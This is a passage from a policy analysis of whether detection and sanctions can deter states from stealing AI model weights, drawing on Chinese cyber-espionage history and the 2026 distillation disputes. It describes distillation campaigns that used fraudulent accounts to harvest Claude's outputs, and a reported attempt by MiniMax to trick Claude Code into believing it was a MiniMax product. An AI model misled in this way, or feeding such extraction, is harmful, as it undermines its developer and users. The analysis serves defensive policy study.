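Separate figures for each country would help settle this, because American threats should have protected American companies most, whereas a clean-up inside the PLA should have reduced hacking everywhere. FireEye reports the decline only for the United States and the 25 other countries together. In the limited evidence from elsewhere, the change looks more like redirection than reform. Segal cites a finding by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose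 nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016, and Segal and Laskai report an increase in Southeast Asia. One group that FireEye tracked stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. It also kept taking over American servers, presumably to launch attacks from them. This pattern suggests that American pressure had some effect on the choice of victims.

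The remaining possibility, which Segal raises, is that the hackers got better at hiding. John Carlin, then the Justice Department's head of national security, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused and calculated. Nguyen thinks better concealment is unlikely to explain the drop. The possibility still matters a great deal for model weights, because a developer can lose everything in one successful theft. Suppose that 60 careless intrusions each have a 1% chance of reaching a company's most valuable files. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. With six careful intrusions that each have a 10% chance, it is about 47%. FireEye's chart would show 90% fewer intrusions even though the risk to the company was about the same.

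FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, the exposure of Chinese operations and American pressure, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise explanation. Pressure probably accounts for part of the decline, and within that part, the financial threat to Chinese companies seems to have had more effect than publicity.

### A quieter return

By late 2017 researchers were reporting that Chinese hackers were again targeting trade secrets in greater numbers. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA) who had run cybersecurity policy at the White House, said that China was violating the agreement. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* quotes him as saying that Chinese behaviour had eroded over the past year. He also said, according to the South China Morning Post, that attacks had dropped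 "dramatically" since the agreement. Taken together, his statements indicate that three years after the agreement China was breaking its promise but still hacking American companies less than it used to.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for China's return to commercial espionage. The first is that Beijing never meant to give it up. It was already planning to move the work from the PLA's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and used the pause to get diplomatic credit. If so, years of naming PLA units mainly taught China to use hackers who were harder to catch. The second is that China kept the agreement only while good relations with Washington were worth something. Once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, China had little left to protect, because a threat of economic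 punishment deters a state only while it can still avoid the punishment.

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department unsealed charges against two hackers linked to the ministry and to a group called APT10. They had allegedly spent 12 years breaking into companies, especially managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Breaking into one provider can give an intruder access to many of its customers, so a count of break-ins like FireEye's would badly understate the damage. The group also took the personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Most earlier charges against Chinese spies and hackers had concerned conduct that ended before the agreement or involved no hacking. In November 2017 prosecutors had charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, over hacking that continued after the agreement, but they did not allege that the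 Chinese government was behind it. The APT10 case allowed the United States to formally accuse China of breaking the agreement, and 12 allied countries issued statements in support.

The accusation had more diplomatic backing than any before it, but its economic consequences were small. Hinck and Maurer cite reports that the Justice Department wanted sanctions on several Chinese firms in 2018 and that the Treasury refused for fear of worsening the trade war. Sanctions had also been close in 2015. In 2018 the Commerce Department did bar exports of American technology to a Chinese chip manufacturer accused of recruiting people to steal from the American company Micron, but that case didn't involve hacking. In the six-step example in the first section, a costly response followed attribution half the time, which looks about right or slightly high for this record.

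China appears to have continued cyber espionage since then. American officials blamed it for the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2024 and gave hackers access to the networks of major telephone companies. The suspected Chinese attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 and the scanning platform that contractors ran from 2018 to 2026 are further evidence. But these cases are poor tests of the 2015 promise, because Xi never agreed to stop ordinary spying, such as breaking into a telephone network or a foreign ministry.

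### What an indictment costs a spy

Hinck and Maurer collected every case they could find since 2014 in which American prosecutors had charged foreigners with hacking or online influence operations for a state, or probably for one. They found 24 cases against 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Police had arrested 6% of those charged, and prosecutors had named no high-ranking officials. All seven Chinese cases concerned economic espionage, and Hinck and Maurer conclude that the threat of more charges "clearly proved insufficient" to make China respect the norm against it.

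Charges are also slow. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* finds that when the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, about three years had passed, on average, since the crimes. By then, a thief would have gotten nearly all the benefit of a stolen frontier model.

A foreign government also cannot easily predict when an accusation will come. Heajune Lee's *Strategic Publicity* (2021) compiled the American government's public attributions from 2010 to 2020 and found no unified policy behind them. They came through four channels, and neither relations with the accused country nor American domestic politics had a systematic effect on the timing. This unpredictability probably makes the threat easier to ignore rather than more frightening, because a hacker who has heard of many thefts and few charges will reasonably expect to be left alone.

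Defenders of indictments reply that charges serve a purpose even when nobody is arrested. *Indictments Don't Deter Cyberattacks*, a 2021 article in the University of Baltimore Law Review's online edition, summarises their argument that charges show adversaries the United States is watching and can identify them. According to research for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), charges may deter individual hackers from working for certain states, but they mostly serve other purposes, such as publishing details of how the hackers operate.

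Being named probably does affect individuals, especially contractors, who have more choice than army officers and may want to travel or keep money abroad. Boyusec, which had reported links to the Ministry of State Security, disbanded about a month after the Justice Department unsealed charges against its employees. Canadian police arrested Karim Baratov, a young hacker who had helped Russian intelligence break into Yahoo. This could matter for weight theft, since the job is harder for a state if contractors have a reason to refuse it. But losing one contractor does a state little harm, because it can hire another or use its own staff.

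Other accused states did not become more cautious. Russia responded to investigations of its sports doping and the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal by hacking the investigators. In October 2018, a month after charges against a North Korean hacker, the FBI warned American companies that North Korea would keep attacking banks.

### A theory of which hackers mind

Nguyen tries to explain why charges seem to work in some cases and fail in others. An indictment marks the accused, and the state behind them, as criminals, even though it will probably never lead to a trial. This should deter a state that steals to raise its standing in the world, because the accusation destroys the standing it wants. It should also deter hackers who do it for the thrill, but not those who want money, since stolen money is worth the same to a criminal outcast. Her main examples are the PLA unit charged in 2014, which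 she classes as status-seeking and deterred, and North Korea's hackers, who are profit-seeking and plainly undeterred. American prosecutors accused three of the North Koreans of trying to steal or extort $1.3 billion.

The idea is plausible and the before-and-after comparison is sensible, but the study has no comparison group. Nguyen examines only hackers whom the United States indicted under one computer crime law. Without similar hackers who were not charged to compare them with, it is hard to say what the indicted hackers would have done without the indictments.

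Another problem is that she infers the hackers' motives mainly from the indictments and the choice of targets. She classes the thefts from Westinghouse and U.S. Steel as status-seeking because China's leaders treat science and business development as marks of national prestige. She classes the theft of 145 million Americans' personal data from the credit agency Equifax, which prosecutors blamed on four PLA officers, as profit-seeking because such data is valuable. Both classifications could easily be reversed. Industrial secrets are worth money, and the Cipher Brief article describes personal data from health companies and data brokers as material for Chinese counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies.

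In November 2018 the United States charged two Iranian men with locking the computers of American cities and hospitals and demanding payment in Bitcoin. The attacks then stopped. Nguyen classes the two as thrill-seekers based on their behaviour, but they appear to have been after money. If so, the case counts against her theory.

She also treats later indictments as evidence of deterrence. She argues that after 2014, fewer and fewer of the Chinese hackers whom prosecutors charged were purely status-seeking, so the others must have been deterred. This assumes that indictments are a fair sample of attacks. Prosecutors can charge only hackers they have identified, and only when they are willing to show their evidence in court. A status-seeking thief who had learned to hide would disappear from the indictments just as a deterred one would. Her own list includes a group working for the Jiangsu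 branch of the Ministry of State Security that targeted aircraft technology until May 2015, a year after the charges that she says deterred such hackers. She also describes the indictment of another Chinese group, APT40, as a failure to deter, even though an international coalition supported it.

Even if the theory is right, it gives the owner of a frontier model little reason to expect that naming the culprit will deter theft. A state could want the model for prestige, but stealing the weights would also save it the cost of training, and the weights are useful for intelligence and military work. Nguyen expects hackers with mixed motives to keep hacking whenever profit is an important one.

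### Commercial secret or national security target?

The 2015 agreement covered the theft of intellectual property by hacking when the intent was commercial. A closed model's weights are certainly intellectual property, so the agreement would cover stealing them over a network if the intent was commercial. It would not cover an employee who carried them out on a drive, because that involves no hacking.

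Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, explains that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security as normal, and that neither defined its limits. In 2015 it emerged that hackers, probably working for China, had taken the records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the files of American government employees. Hinck and Maurer note that the United States treated this as traditional espionage and charged nobody for it, although it was one of the most damaging breaches in American history. Washington had its own reasons to leave such spying alone. Nguyen cites the political scientist Robert Farley's view that it wanted its own agencies to remain free to take foreign secrets, including commercial ones, for national security.

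Burke also points out that many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, which lets China treat stealing them as a security matter. He doesn't discuss AI, but the weights of a frontier model are a strong example, since the same files can be used to plan a cyberattack or answer customers' questions. A state that steals them for its intelligence service can say that it did what every great power does, and it would be right by the standard the United States set in 2015. American politicians strengthen that defence whenever they describe frontier models as the key to national power. Burke described the general problem when he warned that the Trump administration's habit of equating economic security with national security gave China more excuses for commercial spying.

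Lineage tests can't detect most of the uses that the agreement didn't cover. Intelligence analysis, weapons design and military planning fall within the internal-use gap, and they are also the easiest uses to defend as ordinary espionage. A commercial product built on stolen weights is easier to test and a much clearer breach. The norm and the test would therefore reinforce each other over commercial use but do little about secret government use.

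Lineage detection could still provide evidence that was missing in the earlier cases, by showing how stolen material was used. FireEye often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could have served an army or a company equally well, and it said this made the spying hard to classify without knowing what became of the data. Outsiders may never learn whether a factory used a stolen turbine design, but stolen weights in a commercial service may be recognisable, and a match would show that a company had benefited. The state could reply that it took the model for its army and that the company got a copy later, which would leave the original intent in doubt.

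Segal and Laskai want the United States to sanction companies that profit from stolen secrets, especially those that do business in America, because the hackers themselves will almost never stand trial. To do the same for AI models, a government would need to show that a company was using stolen weights, but could worry less about who ordered the theft or why. The threat of sanctions would give companies with foreign customers a good reason to refuse stolen weights, but would give no such reason to an intelligence agency that wanted a model for its own analysts.

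## What followed when copying of American AI was detected, 2025 to 2026

In January 1961, while the great powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the debate was about how to catch a country that broke the ban. Iklé, who later ran the US government's arms control agency, asked what the other countries would do once they had caught one. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim, that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a country "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had already worked on the problem for the research organisation RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (1960).

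Iklé distinguished punitive measures from restorative ones, which only put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. Under restorative measures, a cheat gains if it gets away with it and loses nothing if caught, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. He expected these to deter better, but they also burden the country that imposes them. A thief of model weights has even less to fear from a restorative response, because the owner can't get the copy back.

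He doubted that punishment would follow. The injured country might not want to endanger policies it cared about more, and he expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built many more institutions and sanctions to punish violations. But he warned that countries not threatened by a violation may not join in punishing it.

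Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights, so there is no direct evidence of how the United States would respond to one. The closest recent evidence is from 2026, when American companies and then the American government detected Chinese firms using distillation to copy American models on a huge scale, named the firms, and threatened sanctions.

### The accusations of February 2026

The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

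The firms mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using other software, and reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for reasoning models. Others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

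Anthropic identified the culprits by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, not by testing their models. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

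Anthropic's records are much better evidence of who did the copying than a lineage test could have supplied, and they were available earlier. They exist only because a distiller has to query the original model for every answer. However, only Anthropic holds them, a weakness that a lineage test can avoid. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips, so sceptics have some reason to want an independent check.

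Detection did little to stop the campaigns. The firms reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

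OpenAI made a similar complaint in the same month. Defense One (2026) reports that the company wrote to the House select committee on China, saying that DeepSeek was still trying to distil models from OpenAI and other American companies and was using new methods to hide this.

### From a memo to a threat of sanctions

The White House responded two months later, on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It named no companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an analysis by an advocate of sanctions, the memorandum promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them develop better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly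 told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April. Under the bill, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to put each one on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze a company's property.

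Just Security defends that discretion because it lets a president offer to withhold sanctions if the companies stop, whereas automatic sanctions leave nothing to bargain with. Such an offer makes sense as long as the companies believe they will be sanctioned otherwise. Just Security concedes that the April measures "do not yet impose costs" and that the American record on Chinese theft of intellectual property gives sceptics good reason for doubt.

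In July the warnings became more specific. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Straits Times, describes a meeting that month in Chengdu where American commerce officials told Chinese regulators that some of the copying could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no specific promises. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote on X that where covert distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

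China's commerce ministry responded four days later. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026), it told the United States to stop "smearing and sanction threats", warned that it would take necessary measures if American actions harmed China's interests, and claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. In 2015, by contrast, the prospect of sanctions had brought a senior Chinese official to Washington and led to an agreement within weeks.

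In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) to the three that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the campaigns were the core of these companies' AI development. They also reported that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

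The agencies judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of ordering the campaigns. The Reuters investigation found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

The advisory also contains a mistake about dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released after that period, in August and September 2025. The error may be only in the dates, and the rest of the case doesn't depend on it. An accused company would still use such an error to cast doubt on the other claims, and the agencies published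 few of the records that outsiders would need to resolve it.

The agencies' three main recommendations were that American companies detect the campaigns, alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information about them. Help Net Security adds that providers could quietly switch suspects to less capable models or limit how much reasoning they see. These are measures of denial because they make copying less useful. The advisory proposed no penalty.

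### Whether the copying continued

Anthropic announced further findings in September. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian account of later Reuters reporting, puts them at nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times the February figure, possibly involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The real increase may have been much smaller, because the two totals cover different companies and Anthropic had probably become better at finding distillation. Still, the figures give little reason to think that the February accusations deterred anyone.

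The clearest example is Moonshot, which Anthropic publicly accused in February. According to the September advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model newer than the February report. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to its architecture. If the agencies are right, the public accusation did not deter Moonshot for even six months.

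Reuters published an investigation on 17 November based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

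The documents are better evidence of how common the practice is than of how companies reacted to American threats, because the three research papers that Reuters describes in detail, from November 2024, April 2025 and February 2026, all predate Bessent's warning. The documents also show that a threat would be hard to enforce, since a team that needs 5,000 answers can collect them from an ordinary account in a few days without looking unusual. MiniMax needed more than 2,000 times as many exchanges.

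A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. Companies that expected no consequences would have had little reason to ask, so the question is a small sign of caution, but it doesn't show that the developers stopped copying. They may have been worried about Washington, or about Beijing, which might prefer not to have the dispute get worse.

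### Costs imposed for other reasons

The United States appears to have imposed no sanction for distillation itself. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October it had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List for distillation. The government took other measures against Chinese AI companies in the second half of the year, including two announced on the same day in October, but gave different reasons for them.

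| Measure | Stated reason | Who bears the cost | Would a company escape it by giving up distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans and altered answers, by American AI companies | Distillation | Companies that collect the answers | Yes |
| Order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, signed 24 July and published 19 October | Data security | DeepSeek, and firms whose tools are built on its models | No |
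| Sanctions on five companies, 19 October | Theft of Google's trade secrets | A startup, its investor and three linked entities | No |
| Rule on overseas computing, 19 November | Chinese access to advanced American chips | Companies based in China that rent a lot of computing power abroad | No |

The last column matters because a penalty can deter an act only if refraining from the act avoids the penalty. The order against DeepSeek, for example, would still apply if the company stopped distilling. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security based the order on security flaws in DeepSeek's app and on the risk of officials' prompts ending up in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' systems. The department signed the order the day after Bessent's warning but didn't publish it for nearly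 three months, so for most of that time it could hardly have influenced any other company.

Other Chinese companies might still infer from it that when a firm attracts Washington's attention through distillation, officials may look harder for other reasons to act against that firm, and may welcome one that is easier to defend in court. This would deter them, but only weakly, because nobody outside the government could tell which offence had prompted the penalty.

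General reluctance to hurt Chinese technology companies is a poor explanation for why Washington did not use the sanctions it had threatened. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists American bans on new Chinese drones and consumer routers, and on devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies that regulators consider a security risk.

The law is a more likely obstacle. Distillation isn't illegal, and the Chinese firms broke only terms of service and regional restrictions. That is why Bessent's threat covered only distillation that "crossed the line" into theft, though he didn't say where that line was. People also disagree about how much the copying mattered. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one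 factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Sanctions would have hurt American firms too. Many have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that freezing the developers' property would disrupt payments, hosting and licences and raise hard questions for those firms. Iklé predicted this reluctance in the injured party. Diplomacy may have added to it. The April memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, and the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November. But the computing rule took effect during the Shenzhen summit, so fear of spoiling a meeting can't have been decisive by then.

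### The engineer and the five companies

The October sanctions arose from a case closer to weight theft. Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, stole the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with two firms based in China, according to prosecutors. He founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and the State Department says he advertised his experience at Google and claimed that Zhisuan could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. The secrets concerned the systems on which Google runs its AI, not model weights, and the case did not require a lineage test.

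The government charged Ding in 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of several counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the judge then threw out the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department has asked a higher court to restore those counts.

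The dismissed counts were the ones that required proof of a link to a foreign government, so Ding now stands convicted only of stealing from a company. Prosecutors still lack a lasting conviction on the foreign-government charge despite nearly ideal conditions, with the defendant within reach of an American court and his employer, the victim, able to cooperate. A case built on a model found in another country, with the thieves out of reach, would be much harder.

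On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup programme MiraclePlus, which had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, which is easier to show because it doesn't require evidence that a government was involved. Including an investor also gave other investors a reason to ask where a startup's technology came from.

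This is the most relevant precedent for stolen weights among the US government's actions in 2026, because it comes close to the sanctions that Segal and Laskai proposed in 2018 for companies that profit from theft. A closed model's weights are very likely trade secrets, and a convincing lineage match between them and a product on sale could support the same accusation if the government could also show that the company knew they were stolen.

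The sanctions' deterrent effect is less certain. They came more than two years after the first charges, and they hit a startup and its backers. Sanctions on a company like Alibaba would be much more disruptive because it has partners and customers around the world. The Chinese commerce ministry called the act "egregious" and promised unspecified measures in return.

### Why two Chinese models are late

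By late November, the accused companies showed signs of slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that Zhipu had fallen behind on its plan to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. It had released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027 but might now slip to mid-2027.

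The reported causes of these delays are that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule on computing. The delays therefore don't prove that the American response was working as a deterrent.

The rule closed a gap in earlier controls, which kept Chinese companies from importing the best American chips but not from renting them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Under the rule, anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs an export licence if the data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

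The timing helps to separate the two causes. On 26 November, only a week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was already late. The rule can't explain much of that delay, because a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights) would have been in preparation for months. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same source said the rule could further delay the release, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

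The two measures also affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that blocking distillation has a quicker effect because it disrupts post-training, when developers refine a model they have already built. Losing computing power mainly affects pretraining, the very large first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. This fits the reports fairly well, since Moonshot's problem is mainly computing power and Zhipu's has so far been partly data.

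| Possible cause of delay | What it does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked access to American models | Makes training answers scarcer and less useful | A source blames part of GLM-5.5's delay on it |
| Lost computing power abroad | Makes large training runs slower or impossible | Mostly forecasts, because the rule is so new |
| Fear of punishment for distillation | Would make companies choose to stop | None reported |

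The companies' behaviour also suggests that they did not fear punishment. A company that feared sanctions for distillation would have stopped, or at least done less of it. According to the Reuters reporting that GSMinfo summarises, Moonshot started using Google's and Meta's models after it became harder to get answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This is displacement caused by denial, and Moonshot would presumably go back to the earlier models if access became easy again.

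These reports rest on anonymous sources, and people inside a late project may prefer to blame foreign restrictions for delays caused by engineering problems. Zhipu also still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company has at least partly worked around the problem.

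The computing rule could encourage distillation, because a developer that is short of chips has more to gain from copying answers that another company paid to produce. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times. Anthropic argues instead that large-scale distillation itself takes advanced chips, so restrictions limit it too. Both effects are probably real. The chip shortage will hardly affect small teams that need a few thousand answers, but it will hinder a company that wants to train a flagship model on billions of words of copied output.

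The Commerce Department has said it will review licence requests case by case, so it could use the rule to penalise distillation by refusing companies that copy American models and approving the others. Nobody has reported a plan to do this, so companies don't know of any such condition to respond to.

Restrictions also encourage Chinese developers to switch to Chinese chips, and the better those chips work, the less the United States will be able to threaten next time. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones for now, but thinks the switch may eventually make the industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. He expects it to become clear in 2027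 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

### If the copy were made from stolen weights

Detection did help in the distillation dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had to recognise the campaigns before they could block them, and blocking seems to have slowed at least one competitor. An owner can't block the use of stolen weights, even if a lineage test identifies a copy a year after the theft, because the thief doesn't need the owner's service to run them.

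In other respects, a government would find it easier to respond to stolen weights. Breaking into a company's network is plainly a crime, so nobody would argue over whether the copying was a standard technique. The United States has also now shown that it will sanction companies for benefiting from stolen AI secrets. Losing the weights would be worse than losing some millions of answers, and would probably cause more public anger. But if an intelligence agency stole the weights and used the model in secret, the United States would face an old difficulty in responding, because it regards much of that kind of spying as normal.

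The six-step example in the first section assumed a 50% chance of a serious penalty once investigators had identified the state. The distillation dispute is only weak evidence for a much lower figure, even though the agencies named six companies and none is known to have been sanctioned for distillation. If each company had an independent 50% chance of a penalty, the chance that all six would escape would be 1 in 64. But one government made one policy for all of them, so they are closer to one observation than to six, and the agencies named them only in September.

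The 50% figure for weight theft still seems possible but only weakly supported by the events of 2026. If it were 25%, the overall chance of punishment in the example would fall from about 17% to 8%, and the penalty would have to be worth twelve times as much as the stolen model instead of six. No American action against a Chinese AI company in 2026 was obviously on that scale, except perhaps the computing rule, and being innocent doesn't help a company under that rule.

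## A state's costs and benefits in stealing weights

A thief can use a stolen model openly and face a lineage test, or use it only in secret and give up the gains from public use. The six-step example left out this choice by giving the model a single value and treating its public appearance as a matter of chance. Because the thief can choose, the size of the penalty matters less than how much of the gain depends on open use.

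### The state's decision

The inequality below is an illustration with invented numbers and is not taken from any published study. Some of its letters stand for different things than in George's formula. All values are in the same arbitrary units.

- *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- *V*ᵢ is the value of using the model internally.
- *V*ₑ is the extra value of using it publicly as well.
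- *q* is the chance that investigators match a surfaced derivative, attribute the theft and get the state punished.
- *C* is the cost of that punishment.
- *K* is the cost of the operation.
- *R* is the expected cost of being caught breaking in.

The state steals the weights if

*p* × [*V*ᵢ + max(0, *V*ₑ − *qC*)] > *K* + *R*

The "max" reflects that the state can choose whether to use the model publicly. If the expected punishment *qC* is larger than *V*ₑ, the state keeps the model secret, and public use contributes zero to its gain.

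Lineage detection affects only *q*, and raising *q* can at most reduce the public part of the gain to zero. If *p* × *V*ᵢ alone is greater than *K* + *R*, even a perfect test followed by certain punishment would not prevent the theft.

Two hypothetical states both have *p* = 0.4, *V*ₑ = 4, *C* = 12 and *K* + *R* = 1.5, but one values internal use at 10 and the other at 2. At *q* = 0.1, the first state's net gain is 0.4 × (10 + 4 − 1.2) − 1.5 = 3.62.

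| *q* | Would a thief use the model publicly? | Net gain if *V*ᵢ = 10 | Net gain if *V*ᵢ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 3.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 3.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 | No | 2.5 | −0.7 |

Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.6 reduces the gain of the state with valuable secret uses by less than a third, and it still steals. The same change deters the other state, which no longer steals once *q* passes about 0.19. Detection can deter only a state that values internal use (*V*ᵢ) at less than 3.75 (1.5 / 0.4), provided *q* is high enough.

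With these numbers, public use is no longer worthwhile once *q* exceeds one third. The original six-step figures put *q* at about that level (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33). The less favourable figures from later sections, a 40% chance of a match, 51% of attribution and 25% of a serious response, lower *q* to about 0.05. Both states would then steal the weights and sell access to the model.

For the state with a *V*ᵢ of 10, a *q* above one third changes only how it uses the weights. It steals the same weights with the same operation but keeps them inside its own agencies. The owner benefits somewhat because it doesn't have to compete with a copy of its own product. But it also loses a chance to discover the theft, since a derivative on public sale might have revealed a break-in that nobody had noticed.

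Once public use is no longer worthwhile for this state, only changes in the other terms can deter it. Its chance of success would have to fall below 0.15, which depends on how well developers protect the weights, or the costs *K* and *R* would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 4.

### If the secret may get out

So far, secret use has carried no risk of exposure. Now let *L* be the chance that the model surfaces even though the state uses it only internally. The state then expects to lose *LqC*, and secret use is no longer worth the theft if

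*p* × (*V*ᵢ − *LqC*) < *K* + *R*

With *V*ᵢ = 10, *q* = 0.6 and a harsher penalty of *C* = 20, this becomes 0.4 × (10 − 12*L*) < 1.5, so *L* has to be above about 0.52.

Deterring this state requires the harsher penalty. With *C* = 12, no value of *L* would deter it, because if exposure were certain, it would have less reason to hide the model and could sell it as well, still gaining 0.4 × (10 + 4 − 7.2) − 1.5 = 1.22. With *C* = 20, selling the model openly would lose the state 0.7.

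An *L* of 0.52 would be hard to reach. If each insider has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of talking, as in the earlier example, about 150 people would have to know where the model came from for all five years. For *q* to remain at 0.6, the leak would probably also have to include the weights or some access to the model, which is much rarer than an employee talking.

### What the thief saves

Estimates of a model's training cost, the obvious measure of its value, can differ by a factor of several hundred depending on what they include. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* (2025) relayed a CNBC report that a new Moonshot model had cost $4.6 million to train, compared with the billions that American competitors spend. The two numbers probably measure different things. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and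 colleagues (2026) point out that DeepSeek's similar figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of its V3 model, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

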